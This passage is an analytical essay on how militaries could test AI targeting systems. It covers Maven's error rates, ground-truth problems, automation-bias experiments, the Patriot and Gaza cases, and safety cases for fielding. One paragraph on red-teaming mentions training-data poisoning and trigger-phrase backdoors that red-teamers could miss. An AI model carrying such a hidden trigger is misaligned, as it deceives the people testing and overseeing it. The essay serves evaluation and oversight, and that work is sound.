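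According to press reports in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. These figures don't separate mistakes like missing a tank, which endangers the army's own troops, from mistakes like taking a tractor for a tank, which endangers farmers.

A review of Manson's history of the programme, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Long after Maven arrived there, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, it would make 1,000 false detections across a city of 100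 square kilometres, and people or other software would have to remove them before they became nominations.

The same review describes a case in which Maven detected a civilian faster than a person did. US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. It had taken the analyst 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows how a detector could also prevent harm to civilians.

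Khlaaf told PBS that Maven's average accuracy was as low as 50%, "not far from flipping a coin". She didn't say which tests she meant. The comparison is also misleading, because someone who flipped a coin for each of the 99,000 civilian buildings in the example would nominate about 49,500 of them.

All these results come from earlier models, and the current ones may be much better. A 2026 CSIS explainer reports that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but the explainer gives no accuracy figure. In 2023, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that Maven's detection performance was classified (Via Satellite, 2023). Manson told the US broadcaster NPR that people had assured her the military could keep Maven's errors well under control, but she thought this claim needed continual testing (Burnett and Kelly,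 2026).

### Finding out what was in the building

Testers call the right answer to a test case the ground truth. For images, it usually comes from analysts, who make mistakes when they label buildings in overhead images. If one label in 100 is wrong, a set of 3,000 contains 30 wrong labels, ten times the number of errors the army's threshold would allow. If the model was trained on labels from the same analysts, it may repeat their mistakes and have them scored as correct.

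Testers could find out more reliably what a building is used for by choosing buildings in friendly territory, which they can visit. But a barracks at home may look quite different from an enemy's, and nobody at home has an enemy's reasons to hide launchers in a warehouse.

Kroll and Berzins note that developers typically use up all their labelled data in building and assessing a system, and rarely have a continuing supply of correct answers to compare with its outputs once it is in use. Many companies employ large numbers of people to label data from everyday use, but this is expensive, so they are always tempted to stop.

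A strike can destroy much of the evidence. If investigators can't enter the area, the army has to judge from images of rubble, and its rules for doubtful cases can largely determine the result. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States counted all military-age men killed in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The US government denied this in 2016.

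Recording every strike as correct unless someone proves otherwise can make a system look much more accurate than it is. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 buildings, 50 of which are civilian, and receives proof for only ten of the 50. Its records will show an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 5%. The recorded rate will fall further if the army sends out fewer investigators. If developers then train the next model on these records, they will train it on 40 civilian buildings labelled as military.

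Outside counts of civilian deaths can't give an error rate for target nominations. Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* cites the monitoring group Airwars, which documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. That is strong evidence that many civilians died, but the total can include both people killed beside lawful targets and people killed because someone misidentified a building.

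An army could record unresolved cases as unknown. If it confirmed that 300 of 1,000 buildings were military and ten were civilian, and the other 690 were unknown, the error rate would be somewhere between 1% and 70%. That range is too wide to be useful, but it would show how little the army knew. To narrow it, investigators could study a random sample of the unknown cases. The sample has to be random because the strikes that are easiest to investigate may not be typical.

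It would be better to check a random sample before the strikes. If the invented army investigated 100 accepted nominations a day, it would take 30 days to check the 3,000 needed to confirm that a system meets the threshold. By then it would have struck about 30,000 buildings, and a system exactly at the threshold would have caused about 30 mistaken strikes. But at the army's present error rate of about one in 100, investigators would probably find several errors in the first week, enough to show that the system does not meet the threshold.

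### What benchmarks and red-teaming leave open

Companies publish their language models' scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that such scores can't show whether a model is fit for targeting. They compare the problem to aviation, where an authority certifies a particular design against requirements for its use instead of applying one general test to every kind of vehicle. A model that does very well on puzzles may still fail to work out from three contradictory reports that a barracks has become a school.

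Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, an international lawyer, add that companies do not test models on the law of war or military decision support when deciding whether they are safe to sell. Company tests also tend to take place in controlled conditions, without tired staff, a chain of command or a deadline. They think tests should cover the model, data, screen, users and commanders together, working at the speed of a real operation.

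General benchmarks are still useful for ruling models out. An army shouldn't give a model thousands of intelligence files to summarise if it can't summarise an ordinary report accurately. A newer model with better scores will probably make fewer mistakes on military files. But better scores don't show that its error rate is below one in 1,000, and the improvement may not extend to the language or subject that matters. Khlaaf and Myers West point to evidence that these models are inaccurate in languages other than English, especially Arabic. They say Israeli forces nevertheless used such models to help identify targets in Gaza, sometimes relying on faulty transcriptions and translations of intercepted communications.

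Companies also use red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output and developers then adjust its safeguards. This differs from a military red team that builds decoys. A company's red team may ask for instructions for a chemical weapon, but a model that refuses every time could still label a school an "active launcher site". Khlaaf and Myers West prefer stress testing, in which engineers give the system inputs at the limits of what it should handle and look for dangerous failures in its intended use.

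Red-teaming and stress testing don't give an error rate, because the testers choose cases they expect to go wrong. A system that fails 40 times in 1,000 such attempts may fail far less often in normal use. If the testers find no failures, they may have missed the cases where the system fails. Khlaaf told PBS that, according to Anthropic, about 250 documents in the training data can be enough to change a model's behaviour. If only a particular phrase triggered the change, red-teamers who didn't know the phrase would probably miss it.

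Testing the actual task would be more informative. Testers could plant one recent report of civilian use in each of 3,000 files on buildings, give the files to the hypothetical system's language model, and count how often its summaries left out the report. That would measure one important failure, provided the files resembled real ones.

Such a test is possible only if the model has a definite job. Probasco and colleagues worry about products that companies present as all-purpose assistants for everything from identifying enemy units to sending commands to a drone. Users may try such a product on tasks that nobody has tested, and the researchers recommend limiting language models to a defined set of tasks. If approvers can ask the invented system anything they like, testers can check common questions but will never cover every possible one.

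### What exercises and simulation add

Khlaaf and Myers West describe field testing as a series of steps that includes war games, simulation and technical assessments and ends with live forces. Testing then continues for as long as the system is in use. Exercises are especially useful because the organisers place the targets and therefore know the ground truth. They can plant a school in an old barracks, or move "families" into a warehouse after the last satellite image, and see whether the system still nominates the building as a target.

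Exercises are usually too small to prove a low error rate. If a system makes no errors on 200 targets, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1.5%. Training ranges also lack most of what makes a real city confusing, such as markets, refugees and half-finished buildings.

Exercises may also be part of a system's development. According to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, the 18th Airborne Corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, according to one of the corps' officers, AI had cut the time for targeting decisions from as long as five hours to one and improved accuracy. Exercises are a sensible way to develop software that soldiers will use, but the developers were improving the system in the same exercises that produced these results. An independent test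 would need targets and places that the developers had not worked with.

More recent exercises have concentrated on planning. In the Air Force's DASH-2 exercise, human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the algorithms could still propose bad or nonsensical options. The organisers supplied the targets, so the exercise didn't test whether software could choose the right ones.

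Even for a tool meant to protect civilians, the only reported result may be speed. Shoker and Dorsey relay a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. They note that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time does not mean improving accuracy. Comparing how many occupied buildings staff missed with and without the assistant would give much better evidence of accuracy.

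Simulation can provide many more test cases than exercises can. A computer can generate 30,000 street scenes overnight and include rare combinations, such as a school bus beside a launcher in a dust storm. Defense One reports that developers increasingly train models on artificial images because real pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to get. But Kroll and Berzins warn that nobody can ensure simulated cases will have the same distribution as those in a future conflict. If the same simulator made both the training and the test images, the model may have learned only how the simulator draws a launcher.

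Simulated failures are therefore useful, because engineers can investigate them, but simulated successes shouldn't count toward the 3,000 cases without evidence that the simulation matches reality. Such evidence is scarce in military work. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, had ever been adequately validated.

An army could also run the system during a real operation without acting on its nominations. Analysts would choose targets as usual and later compare the system's nominations with what they had learned about the buildings. This would provide real data without letting the software cause a strike. Someone would still have to establish the truth about each building, and the commander would have to wait to use a promising tool.

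### US test guidance and test offices

US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests and reports to Congress and the defence secretary. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in February 2025 it published a guidebook on testing AI during development. Probasco and colleagues also point to a responsible AI toolkit from the Chief Digital and AI Office and to guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

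How much testing is enough remains a matter of judgement. In a study of the Air Force Test Center's capacity to test AI, the National Academies conclude that it depends as much on a system's users as on its developers and testers. They expect users to compare the system's performance with performance before AI. This is a reasonable start, but an army cannot make that comparison if it never measured its analysts' error rate.

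In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The cut left fewer independent people to question a test plan or notice that a test set contained no schools. It didn't halve the number of tests, because the armed services' own test organisations do most of the hands-on testing.

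The Pentagon's work on language models has also favoured speed. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to create a framework for evaluating such models, for assessing general capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice. The Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", but Khlaaf and Myers West found few details about the unit's test methods.

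In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the Maven Smart System become a formal programme with its own budget line, according to CSIS. He moved its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Formal status could bring clearer requirements and more regular testing. But that office is also responsible for spreading AI through the department, which gives it an interest in good results and makes outside testing more important.

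Shoker and Dorsey think the government's capacity to evaluate military AI is shrinking, and they want states to prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law. The time and staff this requires are a serious objection in wartime. For the hypothetical system, one round of 3,000 investigations would take a team of 13 about six months. In that time, the army would carry out about 180,000 strikes at a rate of 1,000 a day.

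## Judging whether human approval catches the errors

The example assumes that approvers catch 40 of the software's 50 daily errors, but a real army would have to measure how many its approvers catch. The threshold in the example allows about one mistaken strike a day, so approvers would have to catch 49 of the 50 errors, or 98%.

When engineers in chemical plants judge such claims, they count a relief valve, or an operator who responds to an alarm, as a protective layer only if they know how often it fails and it doesn't depend on whatever caused the problem. An operator who reads the same gauge as the automatic shut-off adds no protection when the gauge sticks. In layer of protection analysis, a common method, engineers usually assume that an operator with a clear alarm and at least ten minutes to respond will fail about one time in ten. The approvers could fail only one time in 50, yet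 no alarm tells them which nominations are wrong.

### How long the reviews take

One approver could finish 1,000 reviews in an eight-hour shift at 20 seconds each, which takes 5.6 hours. The same reviews would need 11 approvers at five minutes each (83 hours) and 63 at 30 minutes each (500 hours). Twenty seconds is enough time to read the summary and glance at a photograph. An approver with half an hour could also compare older images, find out where each report came from and call an analyst who knows the district.

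Approvers given more time won't necessarily catch a larger share of errors, and even those who catch nearly all of them may reject too many correct nominations to be useful. Someone who rejected 98% of nominations at random would catch 49 of the 50 errors on an average day, but would approve only 19 of the 950 military buildings. The army therefore also has to measure how often approvers reject correct nominations. If they caught 49 errors and wrongly rejected 5% of the military buildings, about half of their rejections would be mistakes, and a commander who saw those figures might well press them to approve more.

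Approvers can become worse at catching errors when the software improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the software makes 50 errors a day and approvers catch 40, leaving ten mistaken strikes. If developers cut the errors to 20 but the approvers relax and catch only half of them, there would still be ten mistaken strikes a day.

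### What the approver can see

The approver's screen sometimes shows evidence of an error, such as a playground in the photograph of a supposed barracks, but not when the only evidence is in records that the software never received.

Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are visible on the screen and 20 are not. An approver who caught every visible error would still catch only 60% of the total, and 20 mistaken strikes a day would go ahead. To reach 98%, the army could have no more than one invisible error a day, even if approvers caught all the visible ones. Training and longer reviews help approvers catch visible errors, but catching the invisible ones requires information from another source.

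IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* says that recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure and that the software structures the decision before the human is involved. In the invented system, the software selects which of 100,000 buildings the approver sees, which reports go into the summary and which photograph appears beside it. The approver can disagree with the conclusion, but can judge it only from the evidence the software selected.

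### Experiments with civilians

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly outside the military. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

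People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching, those with some knowledge 25%, and those who knew most 16%. This suggests that a short introductory course could make approvers rely more on the software. But the differences are small, and the researchers didn't assign people to different levels of knowledge, so other differences between them may explain the results. These percentages also aren't error rates, because switching was the right choice whenever the advice was right.

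Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference in a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could be wrong, and its advice was random.

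When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Those who kept their answers had been more confident in them initially.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures and that future studies should use people with relevant expertise. Their participants could keep looking at the image, but it didn't show which symbol had been on it, so they had to rely on a fading memory. An approver normally has some evidence in a photograph and a file. But an approver with a persuasive summary and no way to check it is in a similar position to the participants, because the software's opinion may be the best evidence available.

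Expertise probably affects automation bias too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks close to their real jobs. Targeting officers are specialists, so results from the general public may overstate how easily software would mislead them.

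### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted figures were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

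This is encouraging, but 8.3% of 50 errors a day is about four. The cadets' true failure rate would be higher, because the 8.3% counts only cadets who switched their answer and leaves out those who were wrong from the start and received wrong advice that agreed with them. The result also rests on only 20 cases in which a cadet followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues note that they didn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and had military training, but the experiment can't show whether either caused the difference.

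The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers seem to have included trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping an answer that the AI has confirmed isn't rejecting advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of every nine, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice in total, close to the 516 that the researchers counted.

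*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the experiments closest to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa and one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias.

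Shereshevsky is right that many writers have assumed automation bias in targeting without testing for it. But his experiment measured how willing people were to approve a strike, while a safeguard has to stop mistaken strikes specifically. Approvers who trusted software less than they trusted officers might reject more errors, more real targets, or both in equal proportion. The participants also knew they were in a study, where nobody was waiting for their answer or sending them another nomination a few seconds later. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

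Two more studies found little blind deference. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, put people in simulated battlefield scenes and asked them to shoot or hold fire, with or without software that labelled objects. In simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. This result is more relevant to a soldier looking at a person than to an officer looking at a roof. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, no participant who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, though people who defer to a machine may not realise it.

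These findings conflict less than they seem to. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and most kept to what they saw. Holbrook's participants could still see the image but had nothing to check their memory of the symbol against, and most accepted the bad advice. The groups differed in other ways, so this can't be the whole explanation, but the comparison suggests that whether approvers resist bad advice depends heavily on having evidence to check it against. No published experiment has measured what share of wrong nominations real approvers catch over a full shift with a real system.

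### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading towards them and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

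A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge and marked the aircraft as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had no direct link to a headquarters with a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed.

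The board considered the crew fully trained, but the training had concentrated on generic threats instead of the ones in Iraq or how to spot a false alarm. The army had also taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the Patriot, and they did roughly that.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board called for more human oversight and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very rare misclassification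 was likely to happen eventually. A targeting system that scans a mostly civilian city has the same problem.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had lost both the aircraft's own signal and contact with headquarters, either of which might have contradicted the software. An approver considering a strike on a warehouse usually has more than a minute to decide and is not facing an incoming missile. The case for checking another source is therefore stronger than it was for the Patriot crew.

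More scepticism about software isn't always safer. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Approvers who learn to distrust software in general may also dismiss its warnings that civilians are present.

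### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about how people reviewed Lavender's nominations comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. The magazines published their accounts in April 2024 and shared them with The Guardian. According to the officers, Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army approved its broad use after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. If that figure held for the entire list, about 3,700 men were on it by mistake.

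One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. Another defended the practice, saying a junior militant wasn't worth much staff time in a war, so the software's margin of error was acceptable. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. If the first officer's account is accurate, the number of targets doesn't explain why he spent so little time on each, although he may have had other work.

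The Israeli military rejected much of this, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. An article in Justice, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, likewise says a founding principle of the Israeli military is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force.

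Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders chose to accept. If so, responsibility for errors would shift from hurried officers to the people who set the rules. There wouldn't necessarily be fewer errors, since a commander who accepts a 10% error rate accepts it for everyone on the list.

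The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because an army can have a directive that requires independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on a name. Nobody outside the Israeli military has seen records that would show how long reviews usually took, how many nominations the officers rejected, or how many men the military attacked mainly because Lavender had listed them. It is also unclear how the army checked the sample, and whether "accurate" meant that a man was a fighter or only that he had some link to an armed group.

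Gospel is closer to the invented system because it nominates buildings and other sites. An analyst reviews each recommendation and decides whether to pass it on. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said the system produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, whereas people had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. He said forces attacked half of the system's targets. The other half may have failed a review, or the air force may have run out of time or aircraft.

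A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the software's developers had plenty of data on what was a target but little on what wasn't, because analysts had thrown away the material on sites they rejected. Each rejection may have prevented one mistaken strike, but without that material the software couldn't be trained on the rejection and could nominate a similar building the next day.

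### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

Bloomberg reviewed the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which is unclassified but not public, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates each action. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

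Moving from approving strikes to monitoring them reverses what happens when nobody responds. Suppose the staff manage to review 800 of the day's 1,000 nominations and catch 80% of the errors among them. The 800 contain 40 errors, of which eight get through. If strikes need approval, the other 200 nominations wait and cause no harm. If strikes go ahead unless someone objects, the ten errors among those 200 also become strikes, and the total rises from eight to 18 even though the staff are just as careful. Monitoring would also put the software in a stricter class under the US safety standard, if a programme applied the standard faithfully.

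Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure errors of omission in their cadets, so their reassuring result provides little evidence about monitoring. A monitor has to notice a problem and interrupt something already happening, usually without being asked a question.

The doctrine doesn't order anyone to make this change now. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting cautions that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. But Bloomberg's account doesn't mention a minimum review time, a share of errors that monitors must catch, or evidence that they could meet such a standard. On 16 September, witnesses warned Congress that even human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026,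 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Ways to strengthen the review

**Showing uncertainty and sources.** An engineer who followed the hazard analysis would already have the screen show how old the information is, where it came from and what nobody has checked. The Israeli experiment gives only limited support for showing more information, because it showed that detail made people more willing to accept the software's nominations. An army would want detail to raise approval of correct nominations and lower approval of wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work best when they push people to verify the output themselves.

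Labels about quality have a similar weakness. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing. The label had no connection with whether the advice was right, but the cadets could not have known this, and relying on such a label is sensible if it is true. A model's confidence score could mislead approvers in the same way, whereas the date on a photograph at least lets them judge for themselves.

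**Deciding before seeing the recommendation.** Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the AI's advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. But their own participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first probably helps only if the approver has enough evidence to form a firm view. In the invented system, an analyst could receive recent images of a building without seeing the software's nomination, and write down what the building appears to be. The software would then show its conclusion, and any disagreement would stop the strike until someone resolved it.

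**Independent second checks.** If the first approver misses ten errors a day, a second check has to catch nine of them to reach the threshold. It is most likely to do so if it uses different evidence, because the first screen probably couldn't reveal the ten remaining errors. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. This would take few enough resources to run on all 1,000 nominations. It would miss very recent changes in a building's use, and an enemy could add a false school to a public map.

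A second person may also be less independent than they appear on the organisation chart. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has used the targeting software for months could therefore repeat its mistakes even without it. The army could reserve some analysts for second checks and keep them away from the software, though no published military trial shows how many more errors they would catch.

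**Seeded false nominations.** An army can measure how often its approvers catch errors by mixing in target nominations it knows to be wrong. Airport security software tests screeners in the same way, by inserting pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of ordinary bags and recording whether the screener notices. Approvers would have to catch about 150 seeded errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 2% of them. At ten seeded errors a day across the whole team, that takes 15 days, and testing each approver individually takes much longer.

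Seeding may also keep people alert, though its main benefit would be measurement and prompt feedback. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, and his colleagues reported in Nature in 2005 that volunteers searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. The errors that approvers look for are also fairly rare, and adding ten false nominations to the 50 real errors would barely change that.

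The false nominations have to resemble the real errors. Testers could take a school that was once a barracks, restore the old database entry that lists it as one, and see whether anyone objects. If they use only obvious mistakes, the catch rate will overstate how well approvers catch real errors. Testers also need a software lock that stops false nominations from reaching a pilot, because an approver who fails this test has approved a strike on a real school.

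US rules for medical laboratories set a precedent for limiting how many nominations each approver reviews. A technician may examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, and the laboratory must re-examine at least a tenth of those the technician found normal. The invented army would need ten approvers if each reviewed 100 nominations a day. If the army required ten minutes for each review, one person could do 48 in an eight-hour shift, and it would need 21 approvers.

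Extra time alone may achieve little. Most of Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot that gave random advice, even though they could study the final image for as long as they liked, while the cadets were rarely misled despite having only seconds to make their first identification. A minimum review time is therefore most useful when it comes with a task, such as opening the original images or confirming the date of the newest report. No experiment shows how many minutes an approver needs to catch 98% of errors.

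A limit would also reduce harm because the army could carry out fewer strikes. Ten approvers spending ten minutes on each review would review 480 nominations a day, including 24 errors. Even if they caught only 80% of the errors, about five mistaken strikes a day would remain instead of ten. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany make a related argument about lawful strikes. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require an army to attack all of them, and in the past armies often held back partly because they couldn't find or process so many. Software removes that restraint, and a limit on reviews would restore some of it. The limit has to apply on the busiest days of a war, when a commander with 520 unreviewed nominations will have the strongest reasons to lift it.

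## Making the safety case and deciding whether to field the system

Someone has to judge whether the separate tests of the software and of the people who approve its recommendations together justify using the system in a war. British defence contractors and several civil industries use a safety case for this. A safety case divides a claim about safety into smaller claims, each with evidence attached, so a reviewer can see where the argument is weak. The US standard MIL-STD-882E requires hazard records and risk assessments instead, though a US programme could write a safety case as well.

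### A safety case for the invented system

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for making the part of a safety case that covers a trained model. Engineers decide what the model must contribute to the safety of the whole system, turn that into measurable requirements, and specify the data. Developers then train the model, testers verify it, and engineers check that it still works inside the larger system. A failed test can send the work back to any earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to software that recognises pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, and counts 34 items of evidence it produces.

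Turning a safety goal into a measurable requirement is harder for targeting than for a car's braking. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing. This goal becomes a requirement that the model's box around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger than necessary. Camera images usually show whether someone is a pedestrian, but they may not show whether a warehouse is a military objective, because that depends on what people are doing inside it.

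For the invented system, the top claim might be that over the next three months, in this city and with this version of the software, no more than one in 1,000 accepted nominations is a building that is not a lawful target. Harm to bystanders would need a separate claim. The top claim is false today, because approvers let through ten mistaken strikes a day. To make it true, the army could aim to cut the software's wrong nominations from 50 in 1,000 to ten, and the share of those that approvers miss from one in five to one in ten.

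The table shows the claims that would have to hold.

| Claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it | Can anyone support it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the records for each nominated building show its present use | Dates and origins for every record; checks of a random sample against new images | Families moved in after the latest image | Only in part. Software can enforce a maximum age but can't detect a change that nobody recorded |
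| Model: no more than ten in 1,000 nominations are wrong | About 300 nominations from a scan of this city, with no errors | The enemy changes its camouflage, or developers retrain the model | Possibly for the image detector, if investigators can establish what the buildings are. Not for the language model's summaries |
| Approvers: they miss no more than one wrong nomination in ten | About 30 seeded errors in normal shifts, with no misses | The seeded errors were easier to spot than the real ones | No |
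| Conditions of use: staff use only this version, in this city, with ten minutes for each review | Software locks, staff rosters and logs | A commander lifts the limit on a busy day | Locks can stop use elsewhere. Nobody can prove in advance what commanders will do |

Dividing the threshold between the model and the approvers greatly reduces the number of test cases needed. The 300 nominations would give 95% confidence in one claim and the 30 seeded errors would give 95% confidence in the other, so the army could be at least 90% confident that both were true. Testing the whole system directly would take 3,000 cases.

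But the calculation assumes that approvers catch the remaining errors as easily as the seeded ones. A developer who cuts errors from 50 a day to ten will probably remove the easily spotted ones first, such as the detector missing a playground. The remaining ten may involve schools with outdated database entries and nothing unusual on the screen. If approvers miss half of those errors, five mistaken strikes a day will go ahead. Testers may not know enough about these errors to seed similar ones.

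The claim about approvers is the weakest in the table, because no published experiment has measured how many wrong nominations real approvers catch. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to account for both human checking and automation bias when they set a model's requirements. In their example of cancer screening, the acceptable error rates depend partly on how closely a clinician checks the output. A targeting programme that relaxed its model's requirements because of the approvers would likewise need to know how closely they check the model's nominations.

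AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, which fits the image detector. It offers much less help with the language model, a general model that summarises intelligence reports and answers whatever questions users ask. An engineer could leave the summaries out of the safety argument only if approvers decided without reading them.

AMLAS also takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the wider safety case has to justify it. If an army's requirements covered only harm to its own troops, a developer could follow AMLAS fully without considering harm to civilians, such as children in a school.

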